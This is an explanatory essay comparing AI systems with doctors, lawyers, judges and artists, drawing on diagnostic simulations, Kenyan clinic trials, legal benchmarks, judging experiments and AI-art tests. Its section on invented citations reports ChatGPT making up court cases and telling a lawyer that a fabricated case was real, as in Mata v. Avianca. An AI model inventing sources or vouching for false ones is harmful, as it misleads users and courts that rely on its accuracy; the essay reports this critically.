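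Testing an AI's answers can't settle Searle's claim, because he grants that the answers are perfect. Tests also can't show whether an LLM cares about a client as long as people disagree about what caring would look like in a machine. People who judge thinking by its results will say that AI already thinks, while those who take thinking to mean conscious experience will say that none of these experiments is relevant to the question.

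Much replacement can go ahead without settling whether AI thinks. A correct diagnosis of meningitis leads to the right antibiotic whether or not the system understands the word. But a hospital does need evidence of how the system handles unusual cases, such as a patient with two illnesses at once. If the diagnosis depends on feeling the patient's abdomen, the hospital also needs a person or machine that can do the examination.

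A client may want advice that someone will take responsibility for. Rousse and Scapini describe delivering a piece of work as a promise that it will do what it should, and that the provider will fix it and make amends if it doesn't. An LLM can write such a promise, but it has no money to pay damages and no reputation to lose. The company that runs it has both, so it can answer for the advice as a lift manufacturer answers for its lifts. Someone needs a stake in the advice, but that can be the company rather than the LLM.

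Art meant as expression is harder to separate from its maker, and the writer Ted Chiang objects to AI writing partly because an LLM has nothing it wants to communicate. A widower probably doesn't mind whether anyone meant anything by the pattern on his curtains, but when he reads a poem about grief, he may want to know that somebody else has felt what he feels. He can't learn that from a poem an LLM wrote, even if he likes every line.

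## How AI compares with clinicians

Researchers can compare AI with doctors fairly directly because a diagnosis, unlike a poem, is right or wrong no matter who makes it. AI outperforms doctors by the widest margins in simulations, and there is less evidence as the studies get closer to real patients.

### Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors

In many tests of medical AI, the system receives the symptoms, examination findings and test results all at once, but a doctor has to gather them. In October 2026 *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, which works step by step. It decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, orders tests, and revises its working diagnosis as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

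*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation, which uses 304 difficult cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published since 2017. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a woman of 29 whose sore throat and bleeding tonsils have not improved with antibiotics. An LLM called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically, so a request for "blood work" gets nothing. If the file doesn't mention a test, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case. In pilot runs it had replied "Not Available" instead, and people could tell from this that they were on the wrong track.

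MAI-DxO is a single LLM that plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second picks the tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses, and the third looks for evidence against the leading one. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. Another LLM then marks the diagnosis out of five against the published one. A four or five counts as correct, because the patient would get much the same treatment. When doctors marked 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the LLM about only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

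One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected that antibiotics were the cause, ordered tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel considered in its first round that the patient might have swallowed something in hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

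In the Science study, MAI-DxO got 83 per cent of the journal's cases right. Doctors got 36 per cent right with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO got 80 per cent right and doctors got 47 per cent. The emergency result is probably the better guide to ordinary medicine, because the journal chooses its cases partly for their difficulty.

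The title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), suggests more than the comparison supports. The doctors worked alone and were not specialists, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out. The 21 doctors in the earlier version were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The scores show that the system can diagnose rare diseases far better than a single generalist can. That would matter a great deal in a town with no specialist, but the study didn't test the system against the teams of specialists found in large hospitals.

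The underlying model seems to contribute more to accuracy than the panel does. In the 2025 version, o3 scored 78.6 per cent alone and 81.9 per cent as the panel. That gain could be due to chance, although the panel also cut the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 a case. Weaker models gained more from the panel. In a Ukrainian news report on the Science study, Syzov (2026) writes that much of the improvement since then came from stronger models, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. If so, a hospital could get most of the panel's accuracy from a good general model, and scores should keep rising as models improve.

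Every patient in the journal's cases was seriously ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone might do well on these cases but badly in a family practice, where most coughs are caused by colds and each needless biopsy carries a risk. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently.

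### Emergency patients on paper

Researchers from the same hospital had already tested an older model, OpenAI's o1, on the records of real patients. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in Science in April, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) picked 76 emergency patients at random. They gave o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) the text in each patient's record at three points in the visit. At each point, o1 and the doctors listed the likely diagnoses. Two other attending physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them, and said they couldn't tell for most lists whether the writer was a person or an AI. The table shows how often a list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

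| Point in the visit | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right or nearly right about 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two doctors. At admission, when the records contained much more information, the differences between o1 and the doctors were small enough to be due to chance. The two doctors' scores differed by five to nine percentage points, so a third doctor might have done as well as o1, or worse than both doctors.

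The graders gave the same score to only 54 per cent of the lists they both rated. They didn't know which lists came from o1, so their disagreements shouldn't favour either side. But the disagreements do make the percentages less exact, because a one-point difference in score can decide whether a list counts as right.

A more serious limit is that o1 and the doctors worked only from text. A doctor at the bedside can see how distressed a patient is and hear how she breathes, but the doctors in the experiment could not. o1 also benefited from the work of a triage nurse, who had already looked at the patient and decided what was worth writing down, so the result is weak evidence of how an AI would do if nobody had seen the patient first.

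Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, partly because emergency staff often have more urgent questions than the diagnosis, such as who needs treatment first and who can go home. In another of their experiments, on five written cases about managing a patient, an early version of o1 had a median score of 89 per cent, against 34 per cent for doctors with their usual references. But it had no clear lead over doctors in naming the dangerous conditions that nobody should miss at triage. A score that counts each diagnosis equally doesn't reflect that overlooking a heart attack does far more harm than overlooking a chest infection.

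### Live care in Nairobi

Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI as an assistant during real visits. Kenya has few doctors, and much of its primary care comes from clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check what the officer types into the patient's record. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and a red pop-up for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red pop-up before going on, but still makes every decision.

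Penda first considered running the check when an officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change, so the tool now runs whenever the officer finishes an important part of the record.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors who reviewed visit notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. These officers' visits also set off fewer red alerts as the study went on, which may mean that they were learning from the tool. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8 per cent of the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of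 the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, and others for Penda.

In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned the patient three and 14 days after the visit. A panel of Kenyan family doctors then decided whether the treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or received the wrong prescription.

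Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0 per cent). Yet the trial's main result, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, favours AI. A ratio below 1 means that, after adjustment, the odds of failure (failures divided by successes) were lower with AI.

The two figures probably differ because the groups were spread unevenly across Penda's 16 clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, but the raw percentages don't.

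An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose treatment at clinic A, which sees sicker patients, fails 4 per cent of the time without AI and 3 per cent with it. At clinic B it fails 1 per cent of the time without AI and 0.8 per cent with it. AI helps at both clinics, but if officers with AI see 3,000 patients at A and 1,000 at B, and the other officers see 1,000 at A and 3,000 at B, the AI group will have 98 failures in 4,000 visits and the other group only 70. The AI group looks worse because it saw more of the sicker patients. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, which fits this explanation, although the estimate for any single clinic is very uncertain.

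The adjusted ratio of 0.77 is uncertain too. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.55 to 1.08. That range extends from a 45 per cent cut in the odds of failure with AI to an 8 per cent rise. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the most likely effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They designed the trial to detect a fall from 2 per cent to 1, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

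Five fewer failures per 1,000 patients would be a modest benefit at a low cost. The LLM cost about four cents a visit, or $40 per 1,000 patients, so each failure prevented would cost about $8, excluding the cost of building and running the rest of the system.

### Better process and better outcomes

The physician Sumant Ranji uses the Kenyan trial to answer the JAMA paper's forecast that AI alone will outperform doctors who use it. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he draws on decades of attempts to improve health care. Hospitals have long used process measures, which track whether staff did the work properly (such as recording a suitable diagnosis), alongside outcome measures, such as whether the patient recovered. Ranji says that hospitals have often improved process measures without improving outcomes.

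The Kenyan trial measured both process and outcome. Doctors who reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high in the AI group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Ranji writes that the outcome did not improve, although the process did.

Better notes might not make patients healthier, for several reasons. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some notes may have improved more than the care did. Officers also often ignored good advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, but the officers followed only 195 in full, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28 per cent of cases. Most patients in primary care also get better anyway. Treatment worked for about 98 per cent of patients in both groups,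 so better diagnosis could improve little.

Ranji's argument is sound, but he treats the trial as if it had found no effect on treatment failure, when it was too small to tell a modest benefit from none. Only 33 patients died or went into hospital during the trial, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial that large takes time, and by the time this one appeared in June 2026, there were much stronger models than GPT-4o. If regulators required proof of better outcomes for every new model, each one would be outdated by the time they approved it.

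A process measure can substitute for an outcome when other research has linked the two. No new trial is needed to show that patients with bacterial meningitis do better when a doctor recognises it early. The link between a fuller record of a sore throat and the patient's outcome is much weaker. The scores for MAI-DxO and o1 are also process measures, since they count correct diagnoses. How much those diagnoses would help depends on whether a treatment exists and whether the patient would have been correctly diagnosed a few days later anyway.

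### Narrow tasks in breast and bowel screening

The best evidence from real patients concerns software that does one narrow task with images. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers than the usual two readers did. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The AI therefore replaced the second reader for most women, though a radiologist still read every image.

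Finding more cancers may not help, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. So the researchers also counted interval cancers, which women discover between screenings. These tend to be more dangerous, and a good screening programme should leave fewer of them. The trial's final results, published in The Lancet in 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it required far fewer readings by radiologists. Interval cancers are only an indirect measure of lives saved, but a closer one than the Kenyan notes are of patients' recovery.

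The benefit of AI is less clear in bowel screening. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Repici and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 685 patients in Italy to a colonoscopy with or without software that highlights possible growths. Doctors using the software found many more adenomas, but the extra ones were mostly small, and few small adenomas ever become cancer. In 2025 an expert panel writing for the BMJ weakly recommended against routine use of such software, because it expected very little effect on cancers and deaths, and more follow-up colonoscopies. Doctors who get used to the software may also become worse at finding growths without it.

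### Members of the public using chatbots

The argument from access concerns people who take their symptoms to a chatbot with no professional involved, as many already do. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial led by the University of Oxford that tested how well this works. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), chosen at random, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

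When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. People who used the same LLMs named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

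Part of the trouble was that participants often left out details from the written scenario, so the LLM answered an incomplete description. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In many conversations, the LLM named the right condition, but the participant failed to pick it out from the other suggestions.

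These 2024 models already knew nearly enough medicine for the scenarios, so although newer models are much better at medicine, more knowledge can't close most of the gap. An LLM that asked better questions, as MAI-DxO does, might close more of it. The trial also found that simulated patients did not predict how real people would do. That is a reason for caution about MAI-DxO's scores, because its Gatekeeper answers every clear question accurately and in clinical language.

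The result is discouraging for tenants or patients with no professional to turn to, because people in the trial made no better decisions with chatbots than with their usual sources. But their decisions were no worse either, and they were only imagining an illness. Someone who really has a headache may describe it better, or may be too unwell to describe it at all.

### Examination, surgery, follow-up and silence

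No AI treated real patients by itself in these studies. The studies that compared AI alone with doctors used simulations or written records, and the trials in clinics and hospitals tested AI as an assistant. Utah's pilot of AI prescribing may provide some of the missing evidence, but only for routine decisions.

AI's ability to perform a physical examination is almost untested. MAI-DxO can ask whether a patient's abdomen is tender, and the Gatekeeper will look up the answer, but in a clinic someone has to press on the abdomen and judge whether the patient winced from pain or from cold hands. Brodeur and colleagues say that their cases don't represent decisions about surgery, and written cases can't test the ability to operate.

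Comparisons of AI with clinicians also cover little follow-up care. MAI-DxO stops once it names a disease, whereas a family doctor may change a patient's blood-pressure tablets four times in a year, because the first made her dizzy and she quietly stopped taking the second. The Kenyan trial followed patients for 14 days, long enough to see whether an infection clears but far too short to judge diabetes care.

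The simulations also leave out patients who withhold information. The patient who had drunk hand sanitiser admitted it as soon as the panel asked. A real patient might have denied it, and the diagnosis could then have depended on a nurse noticing the empty bottle.

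## How AI compares with lawyers and judges

Legal work is largely reading and writing, so it should suit an LLM better than medicine does. But it is harder to mark than a diagnosis, because good lawyers can disagree about what a clause means, sometimes even after a court has ruled on it. In a dispute, a lawyer researches the law, reviews documents, drafts letters and court papers, advises the client and argues the case, and then a judge decides it. There is a good deal of evidence about how well AI researches the law, reviews documents and decides cases, but little about how well it advises clients or argues for them.

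### Legal research

The fullest comparison with practising lawyers comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. For its *VLAIR* report on legal research, published in October 2025, American law firms supplied 200 typical questions with model answers. A group of lawyers had two weeks to answer them with any tool that didn't use generative AI. ChatGPT and three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) answered the same questions. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for half of the score, source quality for 40 per cent and clarity for 10 per cent.

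The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent. The specialist tools were no more accurate than ChatGPT on average, but they cited better sources. The AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points. On the questions where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9 points.

Part of the gap may come from the marking. The lawyers' answers were shorter and sometimes left out points in the reference answers, though a client might prefer them, and the lawyers got fewer zeros. The lawyers also did better on four of the ten types of question, mostly where the answer depended on context or on the laws of several states. The tools were a self-selected group, because Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part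 and then kept its results private.

Models have improved since, but the best still fail many questions on a stricter test, Vals AI's Legal Research Bench, where an answer passes only if it meets every requirement. The best pass rate rose from 48 per cent in July 2026 to 55 per cent in October, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026).

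### Documents, contracts and drafting

Vals AI's first report, from February 2025, compared AI tools with lawyers on seven tasks (LawSites, 2025). Six involve working with documents the lawyer already has, such as summarising them, marking up a contract or putting events in order. Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025) reports that the AI tools beat the lawyers on four of the seven. The lawyers did better at searching the filings that American companies make to the securities regulator, which takes several rounds of searching. They scored 70.1 per cent on that task, against 55.2 for the only AI tool that attempted it (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025).

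Reviewing a contract takes more judgement than summarising one, because the lawyer has to know which clauses could hurt this particular client. ContractBench has 350 review tasks written by experts and gives more weight to the points lawyers consider most important. In October 2026 the best model scored 58 per cent overall. The best score was 69 per cent on commercial leases and 57 on intellectual property licences. On RedlineBench, which tests negotiating the wording of software contracts, the best model scored 50. Zhang and his co-authors work for micro1, which helped make both tests. The scores compare models with an ideal answer, so they don't show how far a busy lawyer would also fall short of it.

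Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of AI assistance in which senior law students did tasks such as drafting and analysing letters and complaints. Some used a tool that looks up legal sources before it answers, and others used a reasoning model. The legal researchers Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that productivity rose by about 30 per cent to more than 100 per cent, depending on the task. If quality stays the same, a 30 per cent gain cuts an hour's work to about 46 minutes, and a 100 per cent gain cuts it to half an hour.

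The students may have gained more than an experienced lawyer would. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) also reviews earlier experiments with law exams, in which GPT considerably improved weaker students' results. A firm would also have to count the time a senior lawyer spends checking the draft, which depends on how often the AI makes things up.

### Advice and advocacy

AI does well at advice when someone has already asked a clear question. In a study by Nyarko and colleagues (2025), law professors preferred an LLM's answers to the kind of contract law questions students ask over answers written by other professors. Clients' questions are seldom so clear, and a lawyer may first have to find out what the client really wants. Vals AI's test allowed no follow-up questions, so it couldn't measure this skill.

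Studies of advocacy have mostly tested AI on written material. LLMs can write coherent legal arguments, and in a 2022 study of Brazilian federal appeals, language models predicted the outcomes better than human experts did. Such predictions would help a lawyer decide whether to settle, and Meehl's formulas also did well at this kind of prediction. But advocates also question witnesses, and these studies don't show whether AI could notice a witness hesitate and ask a follow-up question.

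More people now bring federal cases without a lawyer, which provides some evidence from real courts. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that judges dismiss complaints written with AI more often than other complaints. The AI may have written bad complaints, or it may have let people file weak claims that no lawyer would have taken. The dismissal rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

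### From single tasks to a finished matter

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built its Legal Agent Benchmark to test AI on longer pieces of legal work. The AI gets a folder of files and has to produce the finished documents. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a version with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of practice, from mergers to bankruptcy. Each task has a list of yes-or-no requirements, and the AI passes only if it meets all of them.

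When Harvey released the benchmark in May 2026, the best system passed about 7 per cent of tasks. On 19 November, the best model in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27 per cent. On LegalReasonBench, another of micro1's tests, the best model earned 51 per cent of the marks, but no model completed any matter.

The same systems score far higher when they get credit for each requirement they meet. In June the best model without special tools met about 83 per cent of the individual requirements on Harvey's benchmark. If a task had ten requirements and the AI had an 83 per cent chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only about 16 per cent of the time (0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.16). To pass nine tasks in ten, it would need to meet each requirement about 99 per cent of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't predict the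 actual scores, but it shows why an AI that meets most requirements can still fail most tasks.

In real legal work, one mistake can also lead to others. An AI that reviews 300 contracts for the buyer of a company might miss a clause that lets the main supplier cancel if the company changes hands. The price, the warranties and the letter of advice would then all be based on wrong information, however well the AI drafted the documents. A human team can make the same mistake, but the partner who negotiates the price may remember the supplier and ask about its contract.

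Gemini 4 Argon's attempts cost an average of $10.55 and took 29 minutes, so even a failed one may be a cheap first draft for a lawyer. With a pass rate of 27 per cent, nobody should send the AI's work to a client unread. But the pass rate doesn't show that human lawyers would do better, since they would also miss some requirements.

### Invented citations

A lawyer's brief relies on earlier cases and cites each one so that the judge can find it. Citations follow a strict form, with two names, a volume number, a court and a year. An LLM that has learned this form can produce a convincing citation even if the case does not exist.

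The problem became famous with *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. His lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts ten of them. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had said it was. In June 2023 a New York judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

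Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps that database of court decisions about invented material. It held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and about 712 by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). It then grew from 1,545 in early June 2026 (TinyApps, *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) to 2,184 on 10 October, or by about five cases a day. Of those 2,184 cases, 1,492 came from the United States (Vaquill, 2026).

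The database can't show how often lawyers who use AI file invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. The count rises when more people use AI and when judges look harder, and it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. It also includes filings by people who represented themselves.

Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, looked at 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that nearly all the firms were small or had only one lawyer. Large firms have staff and databases for checking, but Lawfare reports that AI errors have also reached elite firms, government lawyers and the offices of two federal judges. One of those judges issued an order that attributed invented quotations to the defendants and said the court had denied motions it had granted.

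Legal research tools reduce the problem by searching a database of real cases and giving the LLM the relevant passages before it answers. The LLM can still misread a case or cite it for something it doesn't say. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that leading tools of this kind gave false or unsupported answers between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Dahl and colleagues (2024) found rates between 58 and 88 per cent on legal questions for LLMs without such a database.

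Newer models do better, at least when given the right sources. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the full text of the relevant cases, and it invented nothing in 200 short legal opinions. That is encouraging for work where a lawyer has already collected the cases, but it is weaker evidence about research, where the AI has to find them.

### The arithmetic of checking

These rates are for answers, not citations, but even a low error rate per citation can give a brief a substantial chance of containing a mistake. If each citation has a chance *p* of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, a brief with *n* citations has a chance of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of containing at least one mistake. For 20 citations, that chance is 18 per cent if *p* is 1 per cent and 64 per cent if *p* is 5 per cent. If mistakes cluster, as they did in *Mata*, fewer briefs will contain any, but those that do will contain several.

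The lawyer doesn't know which citation is wrong, so she has to check all 20. Suppose the brief would take her ten hours by hand and five with AI. Confirming that the cases exist might take a minute each, or 20 minutes in all, so she would keep most of the time saved. But she also has to confirm that each case supports the point it is cited for. If that takes 15 minutes of reading per citation, checking takes five hours and the saving is gone. When she wrote briefs by hand, she did that reading before she started to write.

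Cutting the tool's error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent doesn't shorten this work, because the lawyer still has to check all 20 citations. If she checks only ten, there is still a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least one of the others is wrong. To skip the checks and keep the risk for the whole brief below 1 per cent, she would need a tool that gets fewer than one citation in 2,000 wrong.

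A better tool makes the checked brief safer. If the lawyer's checks catch 95 per cent of mistakes, the chance that a mistake remains in the brief is about 5 per cent with the weaker tool and 1 per cent with the better one. Software can also do part of the checking. Confirming that a case exists is easy to automate, and Charlotin has built a program that looks for invented references. If lawyers used such programs routinely, invented references would probably become rare. Citations that misstate a real case are harder to catch, and an opponent or a judge may be the first to notice them.

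### Two experiments with judges

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran tested LLMs as judges by repeating experiments that other researchers had run on American federal judges. In the first, 31 judges decided a simulated appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had adapted from a real war-crimes case. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the judges had to decide whether prosecutors needed to prove that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

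Some judges received an earlier decision that said no such proof was necessary, which pointed towards upholding the conviction, while others received one that pointed towards overturning it. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant. In one version he regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, and in the other he mocked the court and showed no remorse. His later conduct was supposed to make no difference to his guilt.

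GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations of defendant and earlier decision 25 times. When the earlier decision supported conviction, it upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction all 25 times and the unsympathetic defendant's 24 times. The judges upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction 40 per cent of the time and the unsympathetic defendant's every time. No judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Law students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

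Only about eight of the 31 judges saw each combination, and they had an hour to decide, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A judge could also argue that remorse is some evidence of what the general had intended. The AI result is also less clear than it first looked. GPT-4o was given only summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out some of the personal details. When Posner and Saran gave newer models the full text, half of the runs showed some effect of sympathy, in one case in the wrong direction. Still, 12 of the 14 further runs resembled the students more than the judges.

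The second experiment used a more ordinary case. A woman had suffered $750,000 worth of pain and lost enjoyment of life in a car accident, and the judge had to choose between the law of Nebraska, which allowed the full sum, and that of Kansas, which capped it at $250,000. For half of the judges, the case was in Wyoming, which has a fixed rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. For the other half, it was in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The experimenters intended this to be the state where both people had lived.

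GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs, while the 61 federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time. This time the judges did not favour the more sympathetic person. They seemed to dislike the limit on damages, which they applied in 31 per cent of cases although the law called for it in 46 per cent. They departed from the law more often under South Dakota's looser test than under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran point out that the looser test may permit some of those departures, so the score may overstate the judges' mistakes.

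### Better judging, or judging without discretion

One reading is that the models judged better. If a legislature has limited damages, a judge who finds a way round the limit may give one victim $750,000 while another with the same injuries gets $250,000 from a judge who applies it. A defendant can't appeal against a judge's sympathy if the written reasons never mention it. There is also evidence that sticking to the legal question can do good. Under New York law, judges deciding on bail must consider only the risk that a defendant will flee. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that a statistical model predicted that risk much better than judges did, and that using it could cut jailing by about 42 per cent with no increase in crime.

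The other reading comes from legal realism, the school of thought that judges do, and sometimes should, depart from a rule that would produce an unjust result. No legislature can foresee every case, and judges soften the law where it fits badly. Their dislike of damage limits is more than a personal preference, since 14 state supreme courts have struck such limits down. The Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, a year or two after the judges took part in the experiment. Its ruling is a better argument for discretion than the war-crimes judges' unspoken sympathy, because the court openly explained that the limit violated the right to a jury trial, and other lawyers could dispute its reasons.

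Posner and Saran lean towards the second reading because GPT-4o decided like the students. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked an audience whether they would want law students to be judges. The comparison is less decisive than he suggests, because students may be better than judges at applying a clear rule to a case on paper, even though they lack much that a judge needs. Posner and Saran accept that no objective standard shows whether the judges or the model decided the war-crimes case better.

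Discretion may also be hard to add to a model. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction and changed only its explanation. A model can also make the same mistake every time. In the accident case, GPT-4.1 always followed South Dakota's test and never Wyoming's rule, so a Wyoming court that relied on it would have got every such case wrong. Human judges' mistakes vary, which is unfair to the people in front of them but makes it more likely that another judge will notice.

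Posner and Saran suggest that AI could settle small disputes where the rule is clear and widely accepted, with human judges reviewing its decisions. But a case can look routine until somebody notices what is unusual about it, so the judges would need to review more than the cases that are appealed. American courts are not close to doing this. Legaltech Monitor (2026) reports that a federal appeals court criticised a trial judge's use of AI and wrote that it "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". Posner thinks AI may be adopted first in private arbitration, where the two sides can agree in advance on who or what will decide, and the American Arbitration Association has already developed a platform for it.

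## How AI compares with writers, artists and musicians

No authority can settle whether one poem is better than another, as an appeal court can settle what a law on damages means. Saying that AI matches an artist could mean that people can't tell its work from a person's, that they like it at least as much, that it is as original, or that it expresses something somebody wanted to say. Blind comparisons, in which judges don't know whether a person or an AI made the work, can show whether people notice a difference and which work they prefer, but they are much less help in judging originality and expression.

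### Telling AI work from human work

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested whether people could tell poems by famous poets from poems by ChatGPT-3.5, by then an old model. They took five poems by each of ten poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot, and the first five that ChatGPT wrote in each poet's style. Each of 1,634 participants read the ten poems for one poet and guessed who had written them. Their guesses were slightly less accurate than chance. The five poems they thought least likely to be by a human were all by real poets, according to a Nature Asia press summary, *AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*.

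Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, replied in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024) that ChatGPT's poems are easy to tell from those by human poets. Of ChatGPT's 49 poems, not counting one that copied Chaucer, 42 are in four-line stanzas, and most of them rhyme in one of two simple patterns. A rule based only on stanza and rhyme sorts about 88 per cent of the poems correctly. Over 90 per cent of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and Davis thinks almost anyone who first saw five examples of each kind would score very well. But participants who reported more experience of poetry did no better than the others, so general familiarity with poetry doesn't seem to be enough.

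People did a little better with pictures. In the autumn of 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to sort 50 of them, 24 by people and 26 by AI. In *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, on Astral Codex Ten, he reports that about 11,000 took part and the median score was 60 per cent. Many went by style, tending to take nineteenth-century scenes for human work and digital images for AI, though each style contained both. They judged the only human Impressionist picture, a Gauguin, to be AI and all the AI ones to be human.

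Alexander had thrown out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands and avoided human works that were obviously human, so the test shows how well people do without the easy clues. Professional artists scored 66 per cent, and five people got 49 of the 50 right, which is too many to be luck. One artist who did well explained what was wrong with an AI picture of a ruined gateway. "When real pictures have details, the details have logic to them," she said, but the gateway's ornaments didn't look like a worn version of anything. Image generators have improved since then, so a similar test today would probably be harder.

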